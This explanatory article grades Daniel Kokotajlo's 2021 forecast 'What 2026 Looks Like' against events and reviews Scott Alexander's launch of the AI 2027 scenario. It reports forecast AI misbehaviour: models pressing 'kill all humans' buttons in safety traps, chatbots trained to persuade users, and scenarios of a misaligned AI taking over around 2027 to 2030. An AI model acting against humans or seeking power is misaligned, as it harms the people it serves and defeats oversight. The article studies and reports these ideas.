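# Scott Alexander's "Introducing AI 2027" and the track record of "What 2026 Looks Like"

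## Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast, "What 2026 Looks Like"

"What 2026 Looks Like", an essay the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo wrote in August 2021, forecast the development of AI year by year from 2022 to 2026. In April 2025, Kokotajlo and four co-authors published AI 2027, a much more dramatic scenario in which AI far surpasses human ability around the end of 2027. The blogger Scott Alexander, one of the four co-authors, launched it with the post *Introducing AI 2027* (2025) and built the introduction around the older essay, which Alexander judged to have got nearly everything right.

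In 2021, Kokotajlo worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and described himself as a philosopher, not an AI scientist. OpenAI hired him about a year after the essay. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027. Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, joined the project as a part-time volunteer to help with writing and publicity, and takes no credit for the forecast.

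The essay is about language models, programs that learn from a huge body of text to predict which words come next. The best known in 2021 was OpenAI's GPT-3. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) reports that it had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), ten times as many as any comparable earlier model. With some worked examples in its prompt, GPT-3 could translate, answer trivia questions and do three-digit sums. It could also write news articles that people had trouble telling from human ones, but it was weak at judging whether one statement follows from another. It continued whatever text it was given and had not been trained to hold a conversation.

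Alexander remembered the models of the period as weaker and less widely used than they were. He wrote that they needed every trick to add single digits correctly more than half the time, and that only researchers and a few hobbyists had ever talked to them. GPT-3 was better at arithmetic than that, and the day after publishing the essay, Kokotajlo added a note that chatbots in China already had ten million users and a market of $420 million a year. But ChatGPT was still almost sixteen months away.

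### How Kokotajlo wrote it

The essay began as an exercise for a two-day online writing workshop in June 2021, which Kokotajlo organised with Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts and announced in *Vignettes workshop* (2021). Participants were to write plausible future histories, or "vignettes", criticise the implausible parts of one another's, revise, and repeat. According to AI Impacts' *AI Vignettes Project* (2021), one aim was to check that abstract views about AI, such as the claim that it could drive humanity extinct, had at least one plausible concrete version.

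In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) described writing a history of 2022, then treating it as having happened and writing 2023, and so on. The result is a scenario forecast, a dated story of the future in which the author writes each period as the most likely continuation of the one before. Kokotajlo wanted to avoid picking an ending and arranging the plot to reach it, as authors usually do when making up a story. He also thought that people argued about AI too abstractly. He quoted the researcher Buck Shlegeris, who had asked for a trajectory that gave world GDP for every year up to an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid AI progress that reinforces itself because AI does the AI research.

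Each added detail makes the whole story less likely to come true. The probability of the whole story is the probability of its 2022, times the probability of its 2023 given that 2022, and so on. If each of the five chapters had a 50% chance of coming true given the earlier ones, the complete story would have a chance of about 3%. Kokotajlo made the same point, without the arithmetic, in an interview with Collier (2026), *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*. He said that a full story is bound to get many things wrong, and that he sees the method as a complement to ordinary forecasting, in which people put probabilities on separate, well-defined events. The essay doesn't give such probabilities for its individual predictions, so it is hard to tell afterwards which misses should have surprised him.

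Kokotajlo based the technical parts of his forecast on existing trends. He took the falling price of computation and the gradual improvement of algorithms from a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, but assumed that both would move about 50% faster in the near term than Cotra expected, and that companies would be a bit less willing to spend.

### The story, year by year

In the story's 2022, GPT-3 is obsolete. OpenAI, Google, Facebook and DeepMind all have models of about the same size that learn from images as well as text, and they fine-tune these models, or train them further, to answer questions or chat. People pay for the chatbots because they are fun, though intellectuals find them shallow. Programmers build the first "bureaucracies", Kokotajlo's word for systems that chain many model calls together to do a task. The dream is an assistant that can take a request like "Buy me a USB stick"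 and pass it to a small shopping bureaucracy, which searches, compares prices and places the order. The 2022 versions aren't very useful yet.

In the forecast for 2023, the largest models have about half a trillion parameters. Training one takes a year, hundreds of millions of dollars and a significant fraction of Nvidia's chip output, though revenue covers the training cost within a year or so. Investors pour money into start-ups whose products mostly don't work. Commentators argue about whether the models understand anything, and almost half of the people who worry about AI risk now expect some point of no return by 2030. Self-driving cars are still far off.

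In the forecast, companies spend 2024 refining the models they have, and the largest training run stays at about 5×10^25 FLOP (arithmetic operations, the usual measure of a run's size). Kokotajlo had put GPT-3 at roughly 10^23 in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (March 2021; an OOM is a factor of ten), so the story has training runs growing a few hundredfold from GPT-3. The hype fades, and new factories ease the chip shortage. China and the United States fight a "chip battle" with export controls and tariffs. Any effect of AI on economic output is too small to detect.

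Much of the 2024 chapter is about mass persuasion. Russia and others use language models to produce propaganda cheaply. Political campaigns stop optimising for clicks and train models on polling that shows which content moves people towards a given opinion. Chatbot makers reward their models for persuading users to adopt "better views". After an early objection from Grace, Kokotajlo added that he had probably exaggerated how many Americans get their news from social media. The models don't deceive anyone in clever ways. When one goes wrong, the fault is obvious and its makers fix it. For example, one chatbot stalls because its makers rewarded it for long conversations.

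The forecast's milestone for 2025 is AI that plays Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayals in which players negotiate, as well as human experts. Kokotajlo cared about the method: engineers make a large pretrained model one component of a bureaucracy, then train the whole system by reinforcement learning, which rewards success. Developers have lost interest in making models bigger. Models already have trillions of parameters (which is hard to reconcile with the forecast's half a trillion in 2023 and no growth in 2024), and the fashion is to run them for longer, in cleverer bureaucracies, before they answer. Training has also become cheaper. Since 2020, better methods have cut the computation a given model needs by a factor of ten, and better hardware has cut the price of computation by another factor of ten, so a training run that cost a billion dollars in 2020 now costs ten million.

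In the 2025 chapter, safety researchers set traps by contriving situations in which a model could seemingly profit from treachery. Some models press "kill all humans" buttons. Few people are shocked, because in other contrived situations models refuse to press the button, or explain that Islam is true, and anyone can pick examples that support almost any conclusion.

The 2026 chapter begins, "The age of the AI assistant has finally dawned." Developers have extended the method used for Diplomacy to many more games and then to paid work, and people get the services they had dreamed of building with GPT-3. Investors go wild over AI companies, and the chip shortage returns because factories take years to build. World GDP grows no faster than before, and Kokotajlo pointed out that the internet hadn't sped it up either.

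In the forecast, the internet has split into territories, each with its own censorship and propaganda: one for the Western left, one for the Western right, one for the Chinese Communist Party and one for Putin. Kokotajlo gave a partly economic explanation for this. Good censorship and persuasion models are expensive, so small firms use Google's and accept the rules that come with them, and a few big blocs replace the many small bubbles. A "Christian Coalition" that builds its own email, social network and payment system ends up with buggy software and propaganda years behind the best.

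"What 2026 Looks Like" ends with a passage on what Kokotajlo called chatbot class consciousness. In the forecast, hundreds of millions of people use chatbots, and users ask them about their feelings millions of times a day. Inconsistent answers embarrass the companies and flat denials bore the users, so training and market pressure make both less common. The chatbots end up giving a fairly coherent account of their pleasures, pains and an unjust status quo, which spreads online and leads more users to ask. Kokotajlo took no side on whether the account reflects anything real. In the forecast, anyone who does know is unable to convince the rest.

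### Notes-to-self and bureaucracies

Two ideas from the essay have since become standard under other names. A language model produces text a small piece at a time, and each piece comes from one pass through the network, which Kokotajlo likened to a snap judgement. A programmer can get something closer to reasoning by letting the model write down intermediate results for later passes to read. For example, a model asked for 17 × 24 can first write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68 and then add them, instead of having to guess the answer at once.

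Kokotajlo called such text "notes-to-self". It is now called chain of thought, meaning text a model writes to itself, step by step, before it answers. A later version of the 2021 textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* credits chain-of-thought prompting to a 2022 paper by Wei and colleagues, published the year after Kokotajlo's essay. The textbook adds that the instruction "Let's think step by step" also works fairly well on its own.

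A bureaucracy adds a division of labour. Kokotajlo's earlier *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* uses fact-checking as an example. One function splits an article into paragraphs, another extracts the factual claims, another writes a search query for each claim, and another compares the results with the claim. A larger bureaucracy that writes articles could then call the fact-checker as one of its steps. The most elaborate system Kokotajlo imagined runs in a continual loop, taking in data, saving notes for later use, making plans and carrying them out, perhaps with a text file of its goals passed from call to call. Much of that description would fit what engineers now usually call an agent scaffold, the program around the model.

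Kokotajlo's achievement was more in predicting the order and dates of these developments than in inventing the ideas. He told Collier that he had just kept asking what the obvious next step was: from predicting text to chatting, then to writing at length towards a better answer, and then to several agents that call one another and check one another's work. He didn't remember whether anyone was building such things at the time, but the March post points to existing demonstrations of GPT-3 functions that programmers could combine, so he had material to extrapolate from.

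He was also cautious about how well this would work. In the story's 2024, the notes-to-self are disappointing, with models going off in some silly direction and ending up writing gibberish. A bureaucracy can do impressive things, but for most tasks nobody can make one work reliably. Developers fix this a year later by training the whole bureaucracy together.

### The caveats and the unwritten 2027

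Kokotajlo hedged the essay heavily. He wrote that he had to make things up to reach the level of detail he wanted, and that in places he kept a development that seemed implausible to him because he could think of nothing better. He fully expected the real world to "diverge quickly" from the story. He added that anyone who later held that divergence against his judgement should show a forecast of their own from 2021 that was equally detailed and more accurate. This is a fair demand on rival forecasters, but readers can still check his individual claims against events without having made a forecast themselves.

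A better measure of his skill would compare the essay with what well-informed people expected at the time, but there is little evidence of what they expected. Thane (2025), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the essay would have seemed ordinary to insiders in 2021. Kokotajlo recalled that acquaintances at Anthropic and OpenAI had told him it seemed about right. If he remembers correctly, he was partly writing down a view that a small circle already found reasonable and outsiders found wild. He didn't think this counted against the essay, because in his experience good predictions come from watching the right things while nobody else does, and then extrapolating in a fairly basic way.

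Kokotajlo posted the chapters up to 2026 to get feedback for the later ones, and intended to continue until he reached "singularity/extinction/utopia/etc." No 2027 chapter appeared. Alexander's post links the missing chapter to Kokotajlo's job at OpenAI, which limited how freely he could speculate in public. But OpenAI didn't hire him until a year after the essay came out, and his own explanations concern the writing. In his April 2025 introduction to AI 2027, which Manuel reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, he wrote that he had "chickened out".

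He had given a fuller account in a note added under *What 2026 looks like* after ChatGPT's release. When he wrote the story, his median for the arrival of transformative AI was something like 2029, meaning he thought it equally likely to come before or after that date. The story moved faster than his median. As he wrote it year by year, an AI takeover seemed about to happen, and in his unfinished draft for 2027 it does happen, with a "singularity", a runaway technological transformation, around 2027 to 2029. He found the takeover difficult and confusing to write, so he posted the rest without it.

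Kokotajlo wanted this on the record because he suspected that many readers who thought such AI was twenty or more years away had agreed with the published chapters without realizing what they were agreeing to. He argued that by the end of 2026, the AIs in the story already have weak but fast-improving versions of the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research and for taking over, and he asked readers to name any that were missing.

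The note came more than a year after the essay, so there is no public record from 2021 of the 2027 takeover, as there is for the other chapters. Kokotajlo's writing from the time offers some support. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, he gave a 90% probability that 2020's ideas plus a trillion times more computation would have been enough for transformative AI, while Cotra's model implied about 50%. He estimated that a reader who said 80% should move their median date from around 2050 to around 2040. His own 90% would make the date earlier still, which is consistent with a median of 2029 but doesn't establish it.

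## How the 2021 forecast compared with events

Alexander wrote in *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo "got it all right", but named three exceptions. The United States restricted chip exports to China earlier than forecast, AI also learned to play Diplomacy earlier, and the predicted rise in AI propaganda didn't happen. The reputation of *What 2026 Looks Like* comes mostly from four predictions: chatbots, chain of thought, chip export controls and training runs costing over $100 million. Kokotajlo was broadly right about all four, though less accurate on the details.

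### Chatbots

In the 2022 chapter, the big AI companies fine-tune their models to "produce engaging conversation as a chatbot", and the results are fun but erratic. OpenAI (2022) released ChatGPT at the end of November that year. OpenAI fine-tuned a model from its GPT-3.5 series on sample conversations in which human trainers had written both the user's and the assistant's parts. Trainers also ranked alternative replies, and OpenAI used the rankings to build a second model that scores replies. It then used reinforcement learning to train the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores. "Erratic" was a fair description of ChatGPT. OpenAI warned that it sometimes wrote plausible nonsense, and that it could claim not to know something and then answer correctly when the user rephrased the question.

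Kokotajlo had the year right, but he expected slightly more than the public got. He thought people would pay for chatbots because they were fun, but ChatGPT was free at launch. He also expected all the leading companies to have giant models trained on images as well as text, and ChatGPT worked only with text. When a reader commented on *What 2026 looks like* that GPT-3 wasn't really obsolete yet, Kokotajlo admitted that he had expected the models of December 2022 to be somewhat better than the ones then available. The popularity of chatbots was also one of his easier predictions, since they already had millions of users in China.

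### Chain of thought

"What 2026 Looks Like" makes two predictions about models that write down their reasoning. In the 2024 chapter, the models' notes-to-self work badly "even with fine-tuning". In the 2025 chapter, the trend is toward "making them run longer, in bureaucracies of various designs, before giving their answers".

The first prediction was too pessimistic. In January 2022, five months after the essay, Wei, Wang and colleagues reported in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* that putting eight worked examples with written-out reasoning into the prompt more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT models and Google's largest PaLM model on GSM8K, a set of maths word problems. When a model wrote a row of dots in place of the reasoning, or gave its reasoning only after the answer, it did about as well as with no reasoning. The gain therefore seems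 to come from the written steps, which fits Kokotajlo's idea that later passes would read earlier notes. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning, much like the gibberish he expected in 2024, but models with around 100 billion parameters were already past that stage.

The basic technique was also older than the essay. *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, February 2021) described prompts that made GPT-3 break a problem into parts before giving an answer. Reynolds and McDonell credited earlier experiments that users had posted on blogs and Twitter.

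The prediction for 2025 was much more impressive. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* introduced o1 on 12 September 2024, less than four months before Kokotajlo's date. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and o1 did better the longer it ran before answering. On the 2024 AIME, a qualifying exam for the US Mathematical Olympiad, o1 solved an average of 74% of the problems with one attempt at each, compared with 12% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-4o.

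Kokotajlo also correctly expected reinforcement learning to make long reasoning reliable. His term "bureaucracies" fits less well, because o1 normally writes one long text by itself. But OpenAI also set up a small bureaucracy in his sense when it had o1 attempt each problem 1,000 times and used a learned scoring function to choose among the answers, which raised the result to 93%.

### Export controls

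For 2024, Kokotajlo described China and the United States as being in a "full-on chip battle now, with export controls and tariffs". The main American controls came on 7 October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) announced restrictions on China's access to advanced computing chips and parts for supercomputers. The rules also covered supplies for factories in China making advanced chips, such as logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, and the Bureau would normally refuse a licence if the factory's owner was Chinese. All the rules were in force by 21 October.

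Alexander counted the forecast of chip controls as wrong on timing, giving its date as mid-2024. But in "What 2026 Looks Like", Kokotajlo doesn't mention the middle of the year or say when the controls begin. He wrote only that the chip battle would be under way in 2024, and he was right. It is less clear how much credit he deserves, because he was partly extending a trend. The Bureau presented the rules as building on earlier policies and on actions against particular companies.

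He also predicted that the battle would hardly slow hardware progress, partly because AI would be helping to design chips. In their 2026 interview, Collier told him he had overestimated AI's effect on chip design, and he agreed.

### Training costs

Kokotajlo wrote that the biggest models of 2023 would have about half a trillion parameters and would be "costing hundreds of millions of dollars to train". OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, put its training cost at "more than" $100 million, while an outside estimate for GPT-3 was about $4.6 million. Kokotajlo foresaw the important part, a jump of more than twentyfold. It is less certain that the cost reached "hundreds of millions", and Collier made the match look closer by paraphrasing the forecast as "$100 million-plus". Reported sizes for GPT-4 ranged from 1 to 1.8 trillion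 parameters, two to almost four times the forecast.

Any such figure also depends on what it includes. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024) breaks down the development cost of four models, among them GPT-3 and GPT-4. Research staff made up 29–49% of the total, computing hardware 47–64% and energy 2–6%. An estimate for the whole project can therefore be about twice one for chips and electricity alone, and it is unclear from Altman's remark which he meant.

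The forecast that revenue would cover training costs "within a year or so" was correct under any of these estimates. Collier put OpenAI's annualized revenue at more than $2 billion at the end of 2023.

### The misses

Kokotajlo's largest error was about propaganda. In the essay, AI-assisted campaigns boost much of the political content on American social media by 2024, and by 2026 most people keep to one of four internet territories. He told Collier that he had "basically missed this". He also assumed that Kamala Harris would win the 2024 election.

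His usual explanation was that governments, companies and campaigns had been slower to misuse the technology than he feared, but by 2026 he was no longer sure of it. He also thought he had extrapolated the politics of 2021 too far. At the time, he saw many technology companies as openly left-wing and willing to steer public debate through moderation. He expected AI to make them more effective at this, and their opponents to leave and build their own platforms. Instead the companies lost their enthusiasm for steering debate, and some came to support Donald Trump. Elon Musk bought Twitter, but plenty of left-wing users stayed. Collier also suggested a technical reason: developers have found it hard to give models a political slant, and even Chinese models produce much the same positions as the others because they are trained on similar text.

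Kokotajlo still thought it possible that covert AI persuasion is as widespread as he had forecast, since the people who run bot networks don't publish their results. But the internet did not divide as he predicted. People would have noticed if each political camp had its own email, social network and payment system, and Truth Social and Bluesky fall far short of that.

He also wrongly predicted that the chip shortage would ease in 2024 thanks to "lots of new fabs" (chip factories). Jonny Spicer (2025), who graded the essay in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far*, used a Wikipedia list to count seven fabs that opened between 2022 and 2024. Only three seemed able to make chips relevant to AI, and none could make the most advanced ones. Collier said the shortage had got worse, especially for high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need.

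Collier asked whether people who expect rapid AI progress tend to forget how slow the physical world is. Kokotajlo agreed that he had been wrong about factories but did not accept the general point. He had forecast no robots or self-driving cars, and thought he had slightly underestimated how far AI would spread. One bad forecast about factories is weak evidence of a general bias, but the error matters when forecasting how fast AI companies can add computing power.

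For 2024, Kokotajlo also expected the hype to fade because chatbots already had most of the users they were going to get. Spicer considered this one of the two worst predictions, while a reader of the evaluation thought it "completely on the money". Both views are defensible because "hype" is vague. The number of users is easier to check, and it kept growing. OpenAI reported about 800 million ChatGPT users in November 2025.

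Meta's program Cicero reached the Diplomacy milestone in late 2022, three years earlier than Kokotajlo had forecast, but the result meant less than he had expected. He cared about the method, which he had expected to build on one giant general model. Meta instead combined many small models in a design specialised for Diplomacy. Kokotajlo also told Collier that Cicero was "kind of cheating", because it matched human players only as long as they didn't know they were facing a machine. As he remembered it, Meta's own tests had suggested that people who knew could talk it into giving up everything. Cicero's early success is therefore weak evidence of whether AI in general was running ahead of his forecast.

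### Spicer's evaluation

Spicer picked out 35 predictions from the chapters for 2022 to 2024 and published the evaluation on the forum LessWrong in February 2025. Each prediction received a correctness score of 0 if it was clearly wrong, 1 if it was ambiguous or a near miss, and 2 if it was clearly right. Each also received a difficulty score from 1 (already generally known) to 5 (prescient, with no trend to go on).

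| Grade | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | All years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 7 | 5 | 7 | 19 |
| Ambiguous or partly right | 1 | 4 | 4 | 9 |
| Wrong | 1 | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| All grades | 9 | 10 | 16 | 35 |

Just over half of the predictions were fully right, and the share fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024. Every prediction that Spicer marked wrong had a difficulty of at least 3, so Kokotajlo made no clear mistakes about things that experts already agreed on. The post gives totals of 8 partly right and 6 wrong, but the yearly figures add up to 9 and 7.

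Spicer multiplied the two scores to get a prediction's "smartness". On the chip battle of 2024, for example, a grader who asks only whether there were export controls that year gives 2 for correctness. If predicting them in 2021 was "speculative but on trend", the difficulty is 3 and the product is 6. A grader who reads the essay as Alexander did, with the controls starting in 2024, might call it a near miss and give 1, for a product of 3. Oddly, a clearly wrong prediction scores 0 however reckless it was, and a near miss on something prescient (1 × 5) beats a clear success on something experts agreed on (2 × 2).

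Spicer reported a mean correctness of 1.43 and a mean smartness of 3.37. The yearly figures give a mean correctness of 1.34, perhaps because Spicer changed some scores. The science fiction writer Isaac Asimov averaged 0.82 for correctness and 2.50 for smartness in an earlier report by the research group Arb, which used the same rubric. Spicer called the comparison somewhat unfair because Asimov was predicting 36 years ahead on average, and Kokotajlo no more than about three.

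Dividing smartness by correctness gives the average difficulty of the predictions that earned the points. This is about 3.0 for Asimov and about 2.4 for Kokotajlo (or 2.5 with the lower mean), which puts Kokotajlo between "expert consensus" and "speculative but on trend". By this measure, Kokotajlo scored higher because he was right more often, although his correct predictions were somewhat easier than Asimov's.

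None of these numbers is very reliable. Spicer did the grading alone in roughly an hour, mostly by intuition, and had to score items as vague as "the hype is building". Spicer changed several correctness scores after feedback from Eli Lifland, who became a co-author of AI 2027, though Lifland didn't check every prediction or endorse every score. The only other grader was o3-mini, an OpenAI model that Spicer tried on the first two chapters. Its correctness scores differed from Spicer's by 0.75 on average, a big gap on a scale from 0 to 2, but the model had no web search and a knowledge cutoff of October 2023.

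Spicer was especially impressed by the forecast that 2024 would bring no "substantially bigger" models. Altman gave it some support in April 2023, when he said that the era of "giant models" was ending and that OpenAI would improve its models in other ways (Fortune, 2023). But Collier told Kokotajlo that companies did train some bigger models in 2024, and Kokotajlo agreed.

Spicer also praised the forecast's figure of 5×10^25 FLOP for the largest training run. Spicer first cited a model that had used 3.5×10^24 FLOP, less than a tenth as much. On a reader's advice, Spicer then replaced it with xAI's Grok-2, which used 3×10^25. That is close to the forecast, but it doesn't show that Grok-2 was the largest run.

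Spicer had the impression that the specific technical predictions did better than the ones about society, and that Kokotajlo had been too cautious about what AI would be able to do. The individual cases fit this fairly well. Kokotajlo's technical errors were often about timing, since chain of thought and AI that plays Diplomacy both came earlier than he forecast, whereas the divided internet he predicted didn't come about at all. This difference is to be expected, because he could extrapolate trends in computing, but for propaganda he had to guess what companies and politicians would do.

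### The 2025 and 2026 chapters

Spicer's evaluation stops at 2024. For 2025, Kokotajlo gave himself credit for predicting agents that browse the internet, work for long periods and can also chat. He called his account of how they would arise "totally wrong". He had imagined companies would train language models on games, but companies instead built training environments out of maths, coding and web research problems.

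Safety researchers did set up many situations in 2025 in which a model could gain by treachery, and people did argue about what the results meant. Kokotajlo told Collier that he had included models that declare Islam true in the forecast as a kind of control group for the ones that press "kill all humans" buttons. He briefly tried to get ChatGPT to say that Islam is true and mostly succeeded, after a lot of coaxing. The forecast also said that a popular LessWrong post would turn out to be mostly AI-written in 2025, but as far as he and Collier knew, this had not happened.

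The main claim of the 2026 chapter, that the age of the AI assistant has dawned, was right. By December 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The predicted companion that plays video games with its user has not become a major product. Kokotajlo told Collier that he should have done more "napkin math". Processing a game's images is very expensive, and playing Minecraft with customers wouldn't bring OpenAI much extra revenue. Lack of ability is now less of an obstacle. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, after months of play.

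Kokotajlo forecast that hundreds of millions of people would talk regularly to chatbots in 2026. More than a billion people now use AI, so the forecast was too low, although he overstated the number when he told Collier it was "already billions".

Kokotajlo also said he had underestimated economic growth, recalling that he had predicted no GDP growth from AI in 2026. In the essay, he made the narrower claim that AI products had not yet sped up the growth of world GDP. That could be true even if AI added a good deal to output in some countries. He gave Collier no figures, and the full-year data for 2026 aren't in yet.

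There is a chip shortage, as the chapter predicted, but the essay also predicted that factories would first catch up with demand, and they never did. Memory and chip packaging were still scarce in November 2026, according to an International Energy Agency outlook covered in Asianet Newsable's "IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030" (November 2026).

Kokotajlo considered his passage on chatbots' feelings partly right. Companies at first had their chatbots deny having feelings, and some later moved away from that. He had expected bored users and competition to force the change. Collier replied that Anthropic seemed to have acted on principle, because it didn't want to train its model Claude to make a denial that might be false. Kokotajlo conceded that he had probably put too much weight on market forces, but wanted to see whether OpenAI would start copying Anthropic.

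## Alexander's April 2025 post and its argument from the track record

When Alexander published *Introducing AI 2027* in April 2025, the 2021 forecast still had more than a year and a half to run. He pointed this out, but thought the forecast had already been accurate enough for people to take its sequel seriously.

### Kokotajlo's departure and the team

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI's policy team in 2022 and worked on scenario planning. He quit in 2024 because, according to his profile on the AI Futures Project blog, he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly around the time of AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that can do nearly all mental work at least as well as people). OpenAI told him to sign a promise not to criticise the company or lose his stock options. He refused, which according to 80,000 Hours put millions of dollars at risk. The dispute made national news, and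 OpenAI agreed to stop imposing the condition.

On the day of the launch, Alexander told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in Patel's *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), that he saw the refusal as an "incredibly strong sign of honesty and competence". The refusal is good evidence of honesty, though an honest forecaster can still be wrong. People often distrust AI forecasts because the forecasters profit from hype, but Kokotajlo was ready to give up a fortune to speak freely.

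Several people worked on AI 2027. In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), a podcast interview, Lifland said that he wrote the first draft in early 2024 with some help from Kokotajlo, who had the overall vision for the project. Thomas Larsen, founder of the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, joined in mid-2024. Romeo Dean, a Harvard student, worked part-time on the forecasts of computing power and security. Jonas Vollmer handled operations and communications. His investment fund had bought into Anthropic early, which Alexander called a "more practical form of successful AI forecasting".

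Alexander joined the project in October 2024. Lifland told Filan that Alexander spent far less time on it than the other authors but rewrote several drafts, including the last, and probably contributed a lot to its success. The project's *About Us* page credits him with the fun parts of the text and the others with the boring parts.

The team used Kokotajlo's method from 2021. When they reached the end of the story, they threw it away and started over. They also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants play governments and AI companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people.

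### The forecast

In Alexander's summary, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027, coding agents become good enough to speed up AI research substantially, which sets off an intelligence explosion. AI passes human level around mid-year. By early 2028 it reaches superintelligence, meaning it is far better than the best humans at every mental task.

"AI 2027" measures the speed-up with a "progress multiplier", which Alexander explained to Patel as the number of months that researchers without AI would need to match one month of research with it. Lifland remembered the scenario's figure for early 2026 as 1.5, and Alexander thought it reached about 5 by around March 2027. At 5, a company does five months' worth of research on better algorithms in one month, and the resulting AI raises the multiplier further. This feedback takes the scenario from useful coding agents to superintelligence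 in about a year.

In the scenario, governments get involved in early 2027. The United States begins working with its AI companies as it does with defence contractors. China steals the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of the leading American model and stays close behind. In the arms race that follows, both countries cut corners on safety and automate most of the economy by about 2029, despite public objections.

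The story can then end in two ways. If the AI is misaligned, meaning it has goals its makers didn't intend, it could move against humans as early as 2030, once it no longer needs them to keep the economy running. If its makers succeed in aligning it, power passes by default to a few dozen technology magnates and members of the US executive branch, an arrangement Alexander called "technofeudalism". The authors wrote the disastrous ending first. Lifland told Filan they had tried to write a hopeful one that didn't depend on solving alignment in two or three months, but couldn't make it realistic.

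### Median, mode and the "80th percentile"

Right after this summary, Alexander asked whether he and his coauthors really thought things would move so fast, and answered, "Sort of no". The post's subtitle is "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated".

The complication comes mostly from the difference between the mode and the median. The mode is the most likely year for an event, while the median is the date by which the event has a 50% chance of having happened. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 25% in 2027 and 20% in 2028, and spreads the other 45% thinly over later years. The mode is 2027, but the cumulative probability is only 35% by the end of that year and doesn't pass 50% until late 2028, so the median is 2028. Forecasts of new technology often have a median later than the mode, because an invention can come only a few years early but may come decades late.

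A scenario forecast tends to follow the mode, because its author always writes down the most likely next step. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism*, a blog post from a few weeks after the launch, gives the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and serious public unrest, each with a 30% chance of happening. None of them belongs in the story, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. Most such shocks would delay AI, so a story without any of them tends to show AI progressing too quickly. Lifland told Filan that the authors had tried to include enough strange events to avoid this, but probably hadn't.

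Kokotajlo's median was 2027 when the work began and had moved to 2028 by publication. Alexander explained that the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's mode, and "because it would be annoying to change". Other team members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. He suggested reading the scenario as "what an 80th percentile fast scenario looks like", meaning there is about a one-in-five chance of things going at least that fast.

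That description suits some of the authors better than others. In April 2025, Lifland's median forecast for AGI was 2031, three years later than Kokotajlo's, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Alexander introduced Lifland as the top-ranked forecaster on a forecasting platform run by the RAND research institute. So the author with the best record at conventional forecasting expected AGI clearly later than the scenario depicts. Anyone who trusts the scenario because of its authors' records should also shift its dates somewhat later.

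The hedges were easy to miss. In his summary, Alexander writes what "we think" will happen and puts the doubts in the next paragraph. The scenario has a year in its title, and its authors present it as their "best guess". In November 2025 they noted on the website that 2027 had been their modal year and their medians somewhat later.

### How the authors used the record

Alexander's claim that Kokotajlo "got it all right" is partly a joke, since he follows it with "Okay, not literally all" and three exceptions. He says a reader who didn't look at the date could mistake the essay for a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the past four years, but he doesn't list the successes.

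The website for *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) lists four things that "What 2026 Looks Like" predicted correctly: chain of thought, inference scaling (getting better answers by running a model for longer), sweeping controls on chip exports, and training runs costing $100 million. *AI 2027* also says that the essay "got many things wrong", which makes its account more careful than the one in Alexander's post.

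The website is also more accurate about timing. Alexander wrote that the essay came two years before ChatGPT, but the gap was less than sixteen months, so the website's "more than a year" is correct. The difference is small, but Alexander was using the gap to show how hard the forecast had been.

Alexander made the argument most openly in the interview with Patel. He said that the usual fate of a forecast like AI 2027 is "being totally humiliated", but that he was hopeful because Kokotajlo had got the previous one "almost exactly right". Kokotajlo, who was also in the interview, said this was too much hype. He thought the essay had got a bunch of things right and a bunch wrong, and had held up pretty well overall. Alexander told listeners to read it and decide which of them was right. He was more modest in the post, where he wrote that the team had "no illusions that we'll get as lucky as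 last time".

### How much a good record should count

A toy calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the record can show. Suppose a reader in 2025 thinks there is a 60% chance that Kokotajlo is an unreliable forecaster, a 30% chance that he is reliable about near-term trends only, and a 10% chance that he is reliable about the intelligence explosion as well. Suppose also that an unreliable forecaster has a 10% chance of producing a record as good as his, and a reliable one of either kind has a 50% chance. The reader can then apply Bayes' rule by multiplying each starting probability by the matching chance of the record and dividing by the sum of the products (0.26), so that the results add up to 100%.

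| Kokotajlo is ... | Before | Chance of such a record | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unreliable | 60% | 0.1 | 0.06 | 23% |
| reliable on near-term trends only | 30% | 0.5 | 0.15 | 58% |
| reliable on the explosion too | 10% | 0.5 | 0.05 | 19% |

After looking at the record, the reader lowers the chance that Kokotajlo is unreliable from 60% to 23% and nearly doubles the chance that he is right to expect an explosion. But it is still three times as likely that he is right only about near-term trends as that he is right about the explosion too. That ratio doesn't change because the published essay stops before any explosion, so both kinds of forecaster would have done equally well on it.

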